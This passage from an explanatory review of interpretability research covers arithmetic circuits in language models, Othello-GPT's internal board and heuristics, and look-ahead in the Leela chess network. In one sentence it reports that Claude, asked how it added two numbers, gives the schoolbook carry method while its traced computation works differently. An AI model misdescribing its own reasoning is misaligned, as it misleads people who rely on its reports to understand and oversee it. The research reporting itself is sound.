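*Modular Arithmetic* tested a different kind of order, in which the model computes each digit of the answer separately. The researchers looked for neurons that respond to the same sub-problem in different sums. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all contain 7 + 1 in the units column. A neuron whose activation is similar for these three sums and different for sums with other digits in the units column is a candidate for the units circuit. The researchers scored every neuron this way for units, tens and hundreds, using only calculations without carrying.

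They then ran interchange interventions. In their example, the base prompt is 347 + 231 (answer 578) and the source prompt is 261 + 512 (answer 773). If they copy only the units circuit's activations from the source run into the base run, the model should combine the 57 from 578 with the final 3 from 773. It answers 573, which is the answer to neither prompt. If the swap had transferred a finished answer, as the matched transfers between formats may have done, the model would have answered 773.

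However, the swap often failed. The table gives the share of 200 prompt pairs in which the answer changed to exactly the predicted one. Both prompts in each pair had the same first number.

| Model | Calculation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
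| Llama 3 70B | subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

These results come from the best of seven cut-offs for including a neuron in a circuit. The separation between digits was also imperfect. In Llama 3 8B, the units swap for addition raised the probability of the predicted answer by 31 percentage points, but also raised the probability of the answer that had both the tens and units digits of the source by 11 points.

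The circuits are very large. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60.3% of the feed-forward neurons in a layer belonged to one of the digit circuits for addition, whereas 1.5% were enough for high faithfulness in the heuristics study. Swapping this many neurons could transfer much more than one digit. The other digits mostly stayed the same, which is still good evidence for separate pathways, but many of the selected neurons may contribute little or nothing.

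All three models read 347 as a single token, so the results weaken the suggestion that such models can't work digit by digit. Gemma 2 9B, which instead reads and writes one digit at a time, had a large circuit for the hundreds digit it was about to write and none for the units digit. Swapping the hundreds circuit almost always changed the hundreds digit, but that circuit included 70–90% of the neurons in each layer, and the researchers call this test "somewhat trivial".

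Digit circuits need some way to handle carrying. The researchers replaced the units circuit's activations in 347 + 231 with those from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12. The result could be 572, if the circuit supplies only the final 2, or 582, if it also passes a 1 to the tens. The probability of 572 rose much more. A similar test with a carry from the tens to the hundreds gave the same pattern.

The researchers conclude that a separate mechanism probably handles carrying. This is plausible, but they selected the neurons from calculations without a carry, so the method could not have found any that respond only to carries. The experiment is therefore evidence of separate circuits for adding digits, but it doesn't show that the model performs all of column addition.

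### Rough size and last digit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a third arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When this model adds 36 and 59, one path approximates the answer while a parallel path determines its last digit. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97 and the second determines that it ends in 5, the answer must be 95.

Such a model wouldn't need to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the rough path adds the whole numbers. The rough path would only have to narrow the sum to a range containing one number with the right final digit. When users ask Claude how it got 95, it describes the method taught in schools, including the carry, so we can't rely on the model's own explanation to learn what happens inside it. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some of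 the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the tools.

GPT-J's mistakes fit this division of labour. When it gives a wrong number, the answer is too low by exactly ten in 45.7% of cases and too high by exactly ten in 27.9%, so the last digit is usually right even when the size is wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether forgotten carries could explain the answers that were ten too low, but these errors were not significantly more common when the units digits required a carry. They attribute the errors to how the model reads the answer from the helix. Its output scores tend to rise and fall with a period of ten, so the numbers ten above and ten below the correct answer also tend to get high scores.

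A bag of heuristics would make the same mistakes if its rules about the last digit were reliable and its rules about ranges were weak. The errors therefore show which property of the sum the model gets wrong, but not whether it has a general procedure.

### When the sum and the carry appear

*Addition in Four Movements* used probes to find the layers at which different kinds of information become readable in Llama 3 8B Instruct, a version of the model trained to follow instructions. Probes could detect the form of the calculation (such as whether the two numbers were the same) by about layer 14. They could decode carries and sums almost perfectly by layer 19, and the separate digits of the sum only in later layers. The correct answer first became the model's top-ranked token between layers 23 and 31.

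This order suggests that the model forms the whole sum before splitting it into digits, which would conflict with separate digit circuits in layers 15 to 24. But the evidence for the order is weak, because the probe for sums only had to distinguish the ten values in a range such as 500 to 509, and the last digit is enough for that. The probe's success by layer 19 is therefore compatible with a units circuit. The evidence is also only correlational, as noted in the study.

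*The Shape of Addition* gives a more precise description of carrying. It studied Qwen3-4B, which writes its answers one digit at a time, on sums of three ten-digit numbers. For each digit, the researchers define a "carry potential" that measures how much the columns to its right add up to:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ is the sum in the column after that, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry of 1.

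The researchers propose that the model estimates Φ with some noise and then rounds the estimate down. If so, errors should be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare when it is about halfway between two. The model's off-by-one errors followed this pattern, and the best fit (R² = 0.80) had a noise standard deviation of about 0.05. On the fitted curve, a potential of 1.51 almost never leads to an error, while a potential of 1.02 leads to one about a third of the time.

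A second result points to carrying as the weak spot. The researchers used probes to read the column sum and the carry from the activations, then computed the digit from the two, which was right 86.7% of the time. Replacing the probed carry with the true one raised accuracy to 96.0%, while replacing the probed column sum with the true one raised it only to 90.5%. Like the digit swaps in Llama, this suggests that column sums and carries are at least partly separate.

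The researchers also changed the digit the model wrote from 4 to 5 by pushing the activation towards the average for a 5 with a higher carry. This is weaker evidence for a continuous carry signal, because they did this in the final layer, where the activations for a 4 and a 5 differ however the model arrived at the digit. They did not locate the parts of the network that compute the carry.

### A shared representation with many readers

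These studies suggest an answer to the problem the heuristics study left open. A neuron could detect a property of the result from a representation it shares with many other neurons.

Suppose the final position holds the helix for the sum, and a neuron multiplies the cosine on the circle with period 10 by −1. This gives 1 for sums ending in 5, 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6, and lower values for the rest. If the neuron fires only above 0.9, a plot of its activations will look exactly like the rule "the result ends in 5". Other neurons could detect other last digits from the same circle, and neurons that use the large circle and the line would look like range rules. Removing any one of these neurons would mainly impair the model on sums that fit its rule, as ablating heuristic neurons did.

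*Modular Arithmetic* reports similar heuristics in its digit circuits. In Llama 3 8B, a neuron in the units circuit responds to even results, and one in the hundreds circuit responds to results from 900 to 999. The researchers suggest that such heuristics may be fragments of the digit circuits. They base this on plots of the highest-scoring neurons in each circuit and call the result preliminary.

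Some of the labelled neurons don't fit either description. The heuristics study labels one neuron in Llama3-8B as firing for results divisible by 8. The last digit doesn't determine whether a number is divisible by 8, and no threshold on a weighted sum of the helix's nine terms separates the multiples of 8 from the other numbers below 100. Either the model has structure that the helix and the digit circuits leave out, or the label is wrong, which is possible because the matching test was lenient.

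The accounts agree on much of the mechanism. In every model where researchers traced it, attention brings the two numbers to the final position, and later feed-forward layers do most of the remaining computation. Many neurons in those layers respond to simple properties, such as the last digit or the approximate size, and their combined effects favour one answer. All of this, including a common format for numbers, is compatible with the heuristics explanation, because many narrow rules can use the same input.

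The accounts conflict over carrying. Clock includes the carry in a rotation, and Claude's rough path doesn't need a carry. Digit circuits need a separate mechanism to supply the carry, which in Qwen3-4B appears to come from rounding a noisy estimate. Some of these disagreements may reflect real differences between models. Qwen3-4B writes ten-digit answers one digit at a time, whereas GPT-J must produce a whole two- or three-digit answer at once, so there is little reason to expect both to use the same method.

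The other conflict is over whether later neurons depend on a sum that earlier neurons have already computed. They would not in a strict bag of heuristics, but in Clock the neurons from layer 19 onwards depend on the helix built in layers 14 to 18, and the same two stages handle every pair of numbers. The patching results in GPT-J favour Clock. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so a large collection of narrow rules may still produce the sum.

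## Rules for Othello and the board they compute

The arithmetic studies did not establish whether a model's late neurons rely on a sum that earlier neurons have computed. Researchers can test the same question more directly with the board game Othello, because they know that the intermediate result to look for is the board position.

Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board whose four central squares start filled. A move is legal if the new disc and another of the player's discs trap one or more opposing discs between them along a row, column or diagonal. The trapped discs then change colour. Researchers label the rows with letters and the columns with numbers. If F2 is empty, F3 holds an opposing disc and F4 holds one of the player's own, the player may move to F2 and capture F3. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves shows which squares are filled but not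 who owns them.

### A network trained on random games

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to continue such lists of moves. The network, known as Othello-GPT, has 8 layers and about 25 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square a player can move to. It never receives the board or the rules. The training data were 20 million games in which both sides made random legal moves.

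On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but that copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

This training doesn't reward winning, and a bad legal move is as likely to come next as a good one. Othello-GPT can therefore provide evidence about how a network follows rules and represents a position, but not about whether it chooses moves for their consequences. Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 112,000 championship games, whose players did try to win. Its predictions depend on many squares that don't affect which moves are legal, which makes sense if it has learned something about good play. But it too learned only to predict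 moves, and the work on heuristics concerns the version trained on random games.

### Editing the represented board

Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong in every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%.

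The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network represents discs as belonging to the player to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. A weighted sum can't express this either-or condition. Linear probes trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" reached 99.6% accuracy.

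Both groups then edited the represented board to see whether the predicted moves would change. Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations until their probe classified it as holding a disc of the other colour. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because the network otherwise partly restored the original disc from information they hadn't changed. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream.

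If the edited board has N legal moves, the network's N highest-scoring moves should be exactly those. The table gives the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves the network included and legal moves it left out.

| Edit | Study | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable boards | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable boards | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
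| Change a disc's colour | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each wrong move in the top N displaces a right one and so counts as two errors, which means that 0.12 errors per board is about six wrong moves per hundred boards. The second row is the most informative because no legal game can produce those boards, so the network can't have learned their legal moves from examples. As in an interchange intervention, the researchers predicted the exact output in advance. However, each edit changed only one square, and the measure depends only on which moves are in the top N, so a newly legal move counts as correct even if its probability is much lower than the others'.

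The network can also find legal moves without first computing the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these late positions, with 0.11 errors after the edit and 1.99 without it. The researchers suggest that the network contains several circuits for the same task.

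### A rule about A4, B4 and C4

These experiments don't explain how the network gets from a list of moves to a board. In a 2024 interim report, researchers said their best guess was that the network uses a bag of independent heuristics, although they could not "rule out that it also learns a single succinct algorithm".

The model doesn't need heuristics to work out which squares are empty, because a square can never be empty again once a player has moved there. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* describes how attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares have appeared in the list of moves. Immediately after this step, Nanda and colleagues could tell empty squares from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy. Working out who owns each disc is the difficult part.

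*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one rule for ownership in detail. It concerns A4, on the edge of the board, and the three squares directly below it:

If a player has just moved to A4, and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

"Yours" here refers to the player who just moved, because the network is predicting the other player's reply. The rule makes sense because a move to A4 often captures discs down the column. But the move may instead capture discs along the row or a diagonal, and then B4 and C4 keep their previous owners.

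One neuron in layer 1 (the layers run from 0 to 7) carries out the shift. It receives a positive signal from a layer 0 neuron that detects the move to A4. Another layer 0 neuron inhibits the layer 1 neuron if B4 is empty, and three attention heads supply the information about B4. The note doesn't trace the corresponding check for C4.

In a sample of 50 games, the neuron fired after the move to A4 in the 44 games where B4 and C4 were both occupied, and not in the six where at least one was empty. In 37 of the 44, both squares belonged to the player who had just moved. In the other seven, at least one didn't, so the rule pushed the representation in the wrong direction. Later layers corrected the mistake. In one of these games, a probe assigned C4 to the wrong player at layer 2, was inconclusive at layer 3 and assigned it to the right player at layer 4.

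This is a heuristic in the strict sense, since it responds to a few squares and is sometimes wrong. Even where it applies, it is only part of the explanation. In the game where the researchers discovered it, the neuron accounted for about 37% of the network's shift towards "yours" on C4, and the move to A4 accounted for about 60% of the neuron's activation, so the move's effect through this neuron made up about 22% of the shift. Two other neurons with similar effects on the same column contributed another 30% of what this layer's neurons added.

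The note conjectures that the network determines the whole board by combining very many rules like this one, which is a lot to infer from one example. The report's other evidence is that, across many games and moves, the probe's probabilities for squares repeatedly rise and fall from layer to layer. Imperfect rules that correct one another would produce this pattern, but an exact method that is only partly finished in the early layers might also produce it.

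### Neurons for legal patterns

The second half of the network has to turn the board into a set of legal moves. The evidence for this half covers many more neurons. *othello gpt 1* (2025) gives the example of a layer 5 neuron that responds strongly when F2 is empty, F3 holds an opponent's piece and F4 holds one of the player's own. The neuron then raises the score of F2, which this pattern makes a legal move.

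The 2024 report counts 1,036 such patterns. A move to a corner, for example, can capture discs in three directions, and the player's other disc can be between two and seven squares away, which gives 3 × 6 = 18 patterns. The researchers looked for neurons that fire when the board contains any of a group of patterns that make the same move legal. They scored each neuron by F1, which equals 1 only if the neuron fires exactly when one of its patterns is present. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. That cutoff is much stricter than the 60% threshold in the arithmetic study.

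Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 cover 75.2% of the patterns. Relaxing the requirement to an F1 score above 0.9 raises coverage to 90.6%. The true coverage may be higher, because the report's total may include patterns for the four central squares, where nobody can ever move. Counting the patterns over all 64 squares gives exactly 1,036, of which 76 belong to those four squares. If the report's total includes them, 90.6% is about 939 of the 960 patterns for the other squares.

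The researchers also ablated the pattern neurons one at a time, on games containing the relevant patterns. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5% and raised that of other squares by 0.03%. The effect is specific but small, as we would expect if several neurons support each move. As with arithmetic, the researchers would also need to ablate the neurons in combination to show that they work independently.

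In layer 7, ablation instead raised the probability of the move by an average of 15%, so these neurons appear to suppress legal moves. The researchers suggest that this suppression comes from training on random games, where every legal move is equally likely and the network does best by giving them all the same probability. The last layer might then reduce scores that have become too high.

Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves so far. This can help because playing in a corner can't be legal in the first few moves and is much more likely to be legal near the end. Such a rule is a clear example of a heuristic because it doesn't use the board. But the report doesn't establish how the network uses these neurons.

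A move is legal exactly when at least one of the patterns for its square is present, so a complete set of neurons that detected these patterns perfectly would implement the actual rule of the game. The pattern neurons are narrow, but with perfect detection they wouldn't be heuristics in the sense of sometimes being wrong. Whether a long list of exact checks counts as an algorithm depends on how we define the term. The first half of the network, where researchers have traced far fewer rules, provides better evidence for heuristics.

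A thesis by Zhang on a transformer trained on a game provides mild evidence that many components don't have such readable roles. Zhang broke each layer's computation into many features and tried to match each one to a readable rule about the game state. With one method, 58.1% of the features in layer 0 matched a rule with an F1 score above 0.99, but only 1.8% did in layer 5. With another, the share fell from 35.8% to 6.8%. Zhang attributes the failures mainly to a lack of suitable terms for describing the features, so a richer vocabulary might reveal more rules. Still, a list of only the neurons that are easy to describe could mislead readers about how the whole network works.

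### Eight layers and sixty moves

A person who follows a game of Othello updates the board after each move. A defender of Othello-GPT can argue that the network uses heuristics because its design prevents it from updating the board move by move.

Nanda and colleagues note that calculating the board one move at a time would require as many layers as moves. A game can have 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers, numbered 0 to 7. If the network has worked out the board after move 20 by layer 5, the computation for move 21 can use this result only from layer 6 onwards, because attention reads what earlier layers have produced. If that computation updates the board in layer 6, the computation for move 22 can use the update in layer 7, the last layer. The network therefore has to determine the owners of many discs without a finished version of the previous board, and rules that are usually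 right are a sensible way to do so.

This reply weakens any general lesson about what networks tend to learn, because a network that can't run the obvious algorithm is little evidence of what one with enough layers would do. Researchers could test the reply by training deeper networks on the same games and checking whether the misfiring rules disappear.

But limited depth doesn't rule out every exact method. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a theoretical result that transformers with few layers can represent any finite automaton, a system with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Othello is such a system, so a shallow network could in principle track the board exactly. The result doesn't show that training on lists of moves would produce such a network.

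### Does the network have a model of the game?

Many researchers took the board edits as evidence that a language model can acquire a "world model", an internal model of whatever produces its data. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has used the bag-of-heuristics findings to argue against strong versions of this claim. On her view, a world model should be a compact, abstract account of how something works that applies to new situations. A huge collection of local rules can predict legal moves without being such an account.

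The disagreement is partly about what "world model" means. The edits show that Othello-GPT has one if the term covers any internal representation of the board that controls the output, but they aren't enough if the network must also have a compact account of how moves change the board. Mitchell's argument is strongest as a prediction that a bag of heuristics will fail in unfamiliar situations, and Vafa and colleagues developed tests relevant to that prediction.

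They begin with a problem in the usual test, which checks whether a model's next move is legal. In a hypothetical variant of Connect Four, each of the seven columns holds 1,000 discs and the players continue until the grid is full. A model that picks a column at random uses no information about the position, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

Their own tests therefore compare longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same board, the model should accept the same continuations after both ("compression"). If they lead to different boards and a continuation is legal on only one, the model should accept it only after the sequence that leads to that board ("distinction"). In the "detours" test, they sometimes replaced the model's move with a random legal one and checked whether the model could still finish the game legally. The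 table gives the results for the two original versions of Othello-GPT, where 1 is perfect.

| Test | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Distinction, recall | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Legal games, no detours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, 1% chance of a detour at each move | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Legal games, 10% chance of a detour at each move | 0.97 | 0.05 |

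Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

The version trained on random games, which the heuristics report describes, almost passes every test. Whatever rules it uses, they combine into a nearly consistent model of the game. The championship version fails badly, although its top predictions are usually legal. Some of its low scores may arise because the tests count a move as accepted only if the model gives it a probability above 1%, and a model that predicts expert play can correctly give a legal blunder less than that. Its failures on the detours are harder to explain this way, because there the model goes on to make illegal moves.

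Transformers that Vafa and colleagues trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan show the same weakness. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places, and a probe could read its current location 91% of the time, but its compression score was only 0.10. When the researchers gave each turn a 10% chance of being replaced by the legal turn to which the model assigned the lowest probability, only 6% of its routes remained valid. A model trained on random walks scored 0.50 on compression and handled detours much better. The type of training data seems to matter a great deal, and varied data help.

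In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what an already trained network learns from further training. They assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each Othello board, trained the network on a small number of labelled games, and examined its predictions on others. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to different games that reach the same position, and should not systematically give the same label to different positions.

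Learning Othello beforehand didn't help the researchers' transformer. It scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for distinguishing different boards, while a transformer that started from random values scored 0.708 and 0.843. The networks tended to treat different boards alike if those boards had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a network of another design to write out the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. They conclude that the network recovers "enough of" the board for its original task.

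Vafa and colleagues found a more dramatic failure in physics. A transformer predicted the orbits of simulated planets almost perfectly, but after further training to predict gravitational forces, its answers fitted a different, nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. The researchers cite the work on bags of heuristics as support for their interpretation.

This second test is consistent with the board edits. The edits show that a trained network uses the board to predict moves, while the test measures whether further training will build on the board when the task changes. A network could represent the board accurately and still learn the new labels from other features. Also, the top predictions of the networks in this study were legal about 90% of the time, much less often than the original Othello-GPT's, so these networks may have represented the board less well to begin with.

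Yuan and Søgaard (2025) defend the world-model interpretation in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven different language models on Othello and found that the models learned very similar board features, so the board representation is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one network. This similarity doesn't show how the models compute the board, since different collections of rules could produce the same representation.

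In Othello-GPT, many local rules can contribute to one fairly coherent representation of the board, which later layers use to find legal moves. The model also represents which discs the latest move has captured. When Nanda and colleagues removed this information for one disc, the predicted moves largely changed to those that would be legal if the capture hadn't happened, with 0.49 errors compared with 1.69 without the edit. This representation of captures resembles part of a transition model, but it concerns a move already made, and a planner would have to represent the effects of moves that haven't been made yet.

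## Tracing future moves in a chess network

A network that plays chess well would benefit more than Othello-GPT from representing future moves, because the value of a sacrifice depends on what follows it. Leela Chess Zero, the network that solved the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, was built to win games, so researchers can look for such representations in it.

### A single pass and a tree search

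The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers, 24 attention heads in each layer and 109 million parameters. For each square, the input includes the piece that stands there and the squares that some type of piece could reach from it in one move, so the network doesn't have to learn this geometry. After the last layer, a small component called the policy head scores every possible move using only the activations at the square where the piece starts and the square where it lands. It then excludes illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. Anything the network has computed about h4 can therefore affect the knight move's score only if it reaches g6 or the knight's starting square.

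The network also has a value head, which estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing from a position. The full engine adds a search program that builds a tree of continuations, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. The program visits a move more often if the policy head gives it a high probability or if the value head rates the resulting positions well, and then plays the most visited move. This is planning in the demanding sense, since the program generates the position after each move, evaluates it and chooses accordingly. The experiments below examine the network without the search program.

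### Puzzles that a small network fails

Many chess positions don't call for look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela always uses it. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of at least three moves. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's arrival on h4 is the third. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

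- A much smaller chess network, with 390,000 parameters, gives each of the solver's moves a probability of 10% or less.
- Leela gives each of these moves a probability of at least 50%.
- The small network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the continuation is predictable.

About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained. The small network's failure on them suggests that simple patterns aren't enough to solve them. Leela had to find the correct line because otherwise the researchers wouldn't know which future moves to look for. The selection also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece.

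For activation patching, each puzzle also needs an altered position in which the winning move no longer works. A random change would affect too many parts of the network, so the researchers searched for subtle ones. They measured effects in log odds, which for a move with probability p are

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Their procedure had four steps:

1. Generate a few hundred variants of the position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece to an empty square.
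2. Keep the variants in which Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10%, while the small network's log odds for it fall by no more than 0.2 (for example, from 50% to 45%).
3. Drop variants that make the position much better for the player, because these often just offer something more attractive, such as a free queen.
4. Of the rest, use the variant that changes the small network's move probabilities least.

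### The knight sacrifice, layer by layer

In the knight puzzle, Black's king is on h8 behind a pawn on h7. The knight gives check on g6, and the pawn has to capture it, which opens the file in front of the king. The rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives mate. The altered position differs at h6, between h4 and the king. A pawn there, for example, would block the rook's check, and White would have lost a knight for nothing.

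The researchers patched activations from the altered position into the original one, one square and layer at a time. Patching early layers had the largest effect at h6, where the two positions differ. In middle layers h4 became important, although both positions are identical there. In late layers patching g6 had the largest effect, as expected, because the policy head computes the knight move's score from that square.

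The same sequence appeared on average across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square. These averaged only 0.55. The comparison is demanding because it sets one square chosen in advance against whichever of 61 others had the largest effect.

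The opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it lands on a separate square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move any worse. Either would explain the result, but the case for planning remains incomplete. The rook's check works only because the pawn has left h7, so a transition model would have to represent the opponent's capture.

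The researchers next looked for the route information takes from h4 to g6. One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than any other. Like every head, it has 4,096 attention entries, which determine how strongly each of the 64 squares draws on each other square. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest entry was the one that lets the first move's landing square draw on the third move's. Setting this entry to zero lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together. The researchers describe this as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

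Other heads seem to process what a piece will do after it arrives. Out of 360 heads, the researchers identified 22 whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. They then took the heads that matched the piece making the third move and blocked them from carrying information away from its landing square. For a rook going from d4 to h4, they would block the rook heads from carrying information from h4 to any square except d4. The network could still represent the rook's move but would lose much of the information about what the rook attacks from h4. They used only puzzles with lines longer than three moves, so that the third move had further consequences. In 60% of these puzzles, the correct move's log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for the wrong kind of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

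This result comes closer than any other in the study to showing a transition model, because the effect depends on which piece will stand on the square. The researchers acknowledge that the heads probably also have simpler functions that don't involve future moves. Other heads are likely to contribute to the look-ahead.

### Reading the third move from the activations

The researchers also trained a probe to identify the third move. It starts from the landing square of the first move, which Leela's output provides, and scores every square y as a possible landing square for the third:

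score(y) = (U × activations at y) · (V × activations at the first move's square) + c.

U and V are learned tables that each reduce a square's 768 activations to 32 numbers. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and c is a learned constant. This form copies how L12H12 links two squares. In the knight puzzle, h4 should get the highest score. A second probe of the same form then takes the landing square and predicts the piece's starting square, here d4.

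The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. After layer 12, the first probe predicted the correct landing square in 92% of cases. Probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights were correct in only 15%, so the probe isn't solving the puzzles by itself.

The figure applies only to puzzles with one clear continuation that Leela finds when it reaches the later positions. A copy with random weights is also a weak control, because it contains no chess knowledge. A trained network that relies on shallow patterns would be a stricter control, since the third move might be easy to read from it too. The patching experiments provide the evidence that Leela uses the information stored at these squares, but they don't replace the rook's move with a different future move, as plan-editing experiments in Sokoban do.

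### Longer lines and different kinds of position

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The count includes the opponent's turns, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. Probes could still find the seventh move's landing square more often than in a random network, but their accuracy fell steadily with distance and was low by that point. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of first move in most kinds of five-move puzzle. Cruz concludes that seven moves is close to the network's limit.

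He also sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight sacrifice is type 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third elsewhere. L12H12 was the most important head for this type but mattered less for the others. Puzzles of type 111, in which all three moves land on one square, depended more on two heads in layer 11. In types 122 and 123, no single head had a strong effect. Jenner and colleagues had already found weaker effects where the first two moves land on different squares, so their results for sacrifices may not extend to tactics in general.

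The effect of the fifth move's landing square also depended on the type. It was strong in type 11223, where the opponent twice captures on the square the player has just moved to and the fifth move lands elsewhere. There was hardly any effect in type 11233, where the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. Cruz found similar regularities at different depths and suggests that L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7.

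Head L12H12 mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, mattered more in lines that don't. This looks more like several partly specialised mechanisms carrying information about future moves than like one planner.

### A store of tactical patterns

A commenter on a post about the study by Jenner and colleagues proposed an explanation for all of this evidence that doesn't involve look-ahead. A network might learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It would then learn exceptions from positions where the sacrifice fails. For instance, the move is bad if a black bishop on d2 can move to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. This network would also need information about h4, because its rule depends on whether the rook can safely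 go there. Patching h4 would therefore disrupt its choice of move, even though it never calculates the moves that follow.

The selection of puzzles doesn't resolve this objection. It excluded positions that a network with 390,000 parameters can solve, but Leela has about 280 times as many parameters, which leaves room for far more patterns and exceptions. Leela's advantage over the small network on these puzzles could therefore come from look-ahead or from a larger store of patterns. The altered positions have the same limitation, because a sufficiently detailed pattern would also respond to a new pawn on h6.

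According to the commenter, the two kinds of network would behave differently in unfamiliar positions. Suppose no training position showed a bishop blocking this kind of mate. A network that relies on patterns would still recommend the knight sacrifice, even if it could work out elsewhere that a bishop on d2 reaches h6. A network that looks ahead would reach the position after the rook's check, find that the bishop can block the check, and reject the sacrifice.

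Jenner replied that the two explanations lie on a spectrum. A network could learn the pattern only for these exact squares, or also apply it to the mirror-image position with the king on a8. It could learn more generally that the pawn on h7 can't safely leave its file, which would also let other pieces capture on g6. Extending the rule in this way could turn a narrow pattern into a very general algorithm. He places Leela somewhere in the middle, and cites the attention heads as evidence that it uses the same mechanisms for future moves in a broad range of positions.

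The commenter proposed a test that doesn't need a sharp boundary. A researcher would train a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position leads to forced mate, leaving one tactical pattern out of the mate-prediction examples but keeping it in the move-choice examples. If the network looks ahead, it should still predict mate for that pattern, because it can follow the moves it has learned to the final position. Jenner expected the network to succeed with a very narrow pattern but was less sure about a broad one, such as all mates on the back rank. He also pointed out that the two predictions might generalise together because they share most of the network. This would make a success hard to interpret, though a failure would still be strong evidence against general look-ahead.

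The piece-specific heads support look-ahead. If Leela had learned each tactic separately, we would have little reason to expect the rook heads to matter whenever a rook makes the third move, across thousands of different puzzles. The repeated role of L12H12 at different squares and depths also supports look-ahead. Stored patterns could still produce these results if they shared parts for working out where pieces can go, but the more they share, the closer this explanation comes to Jenner's.

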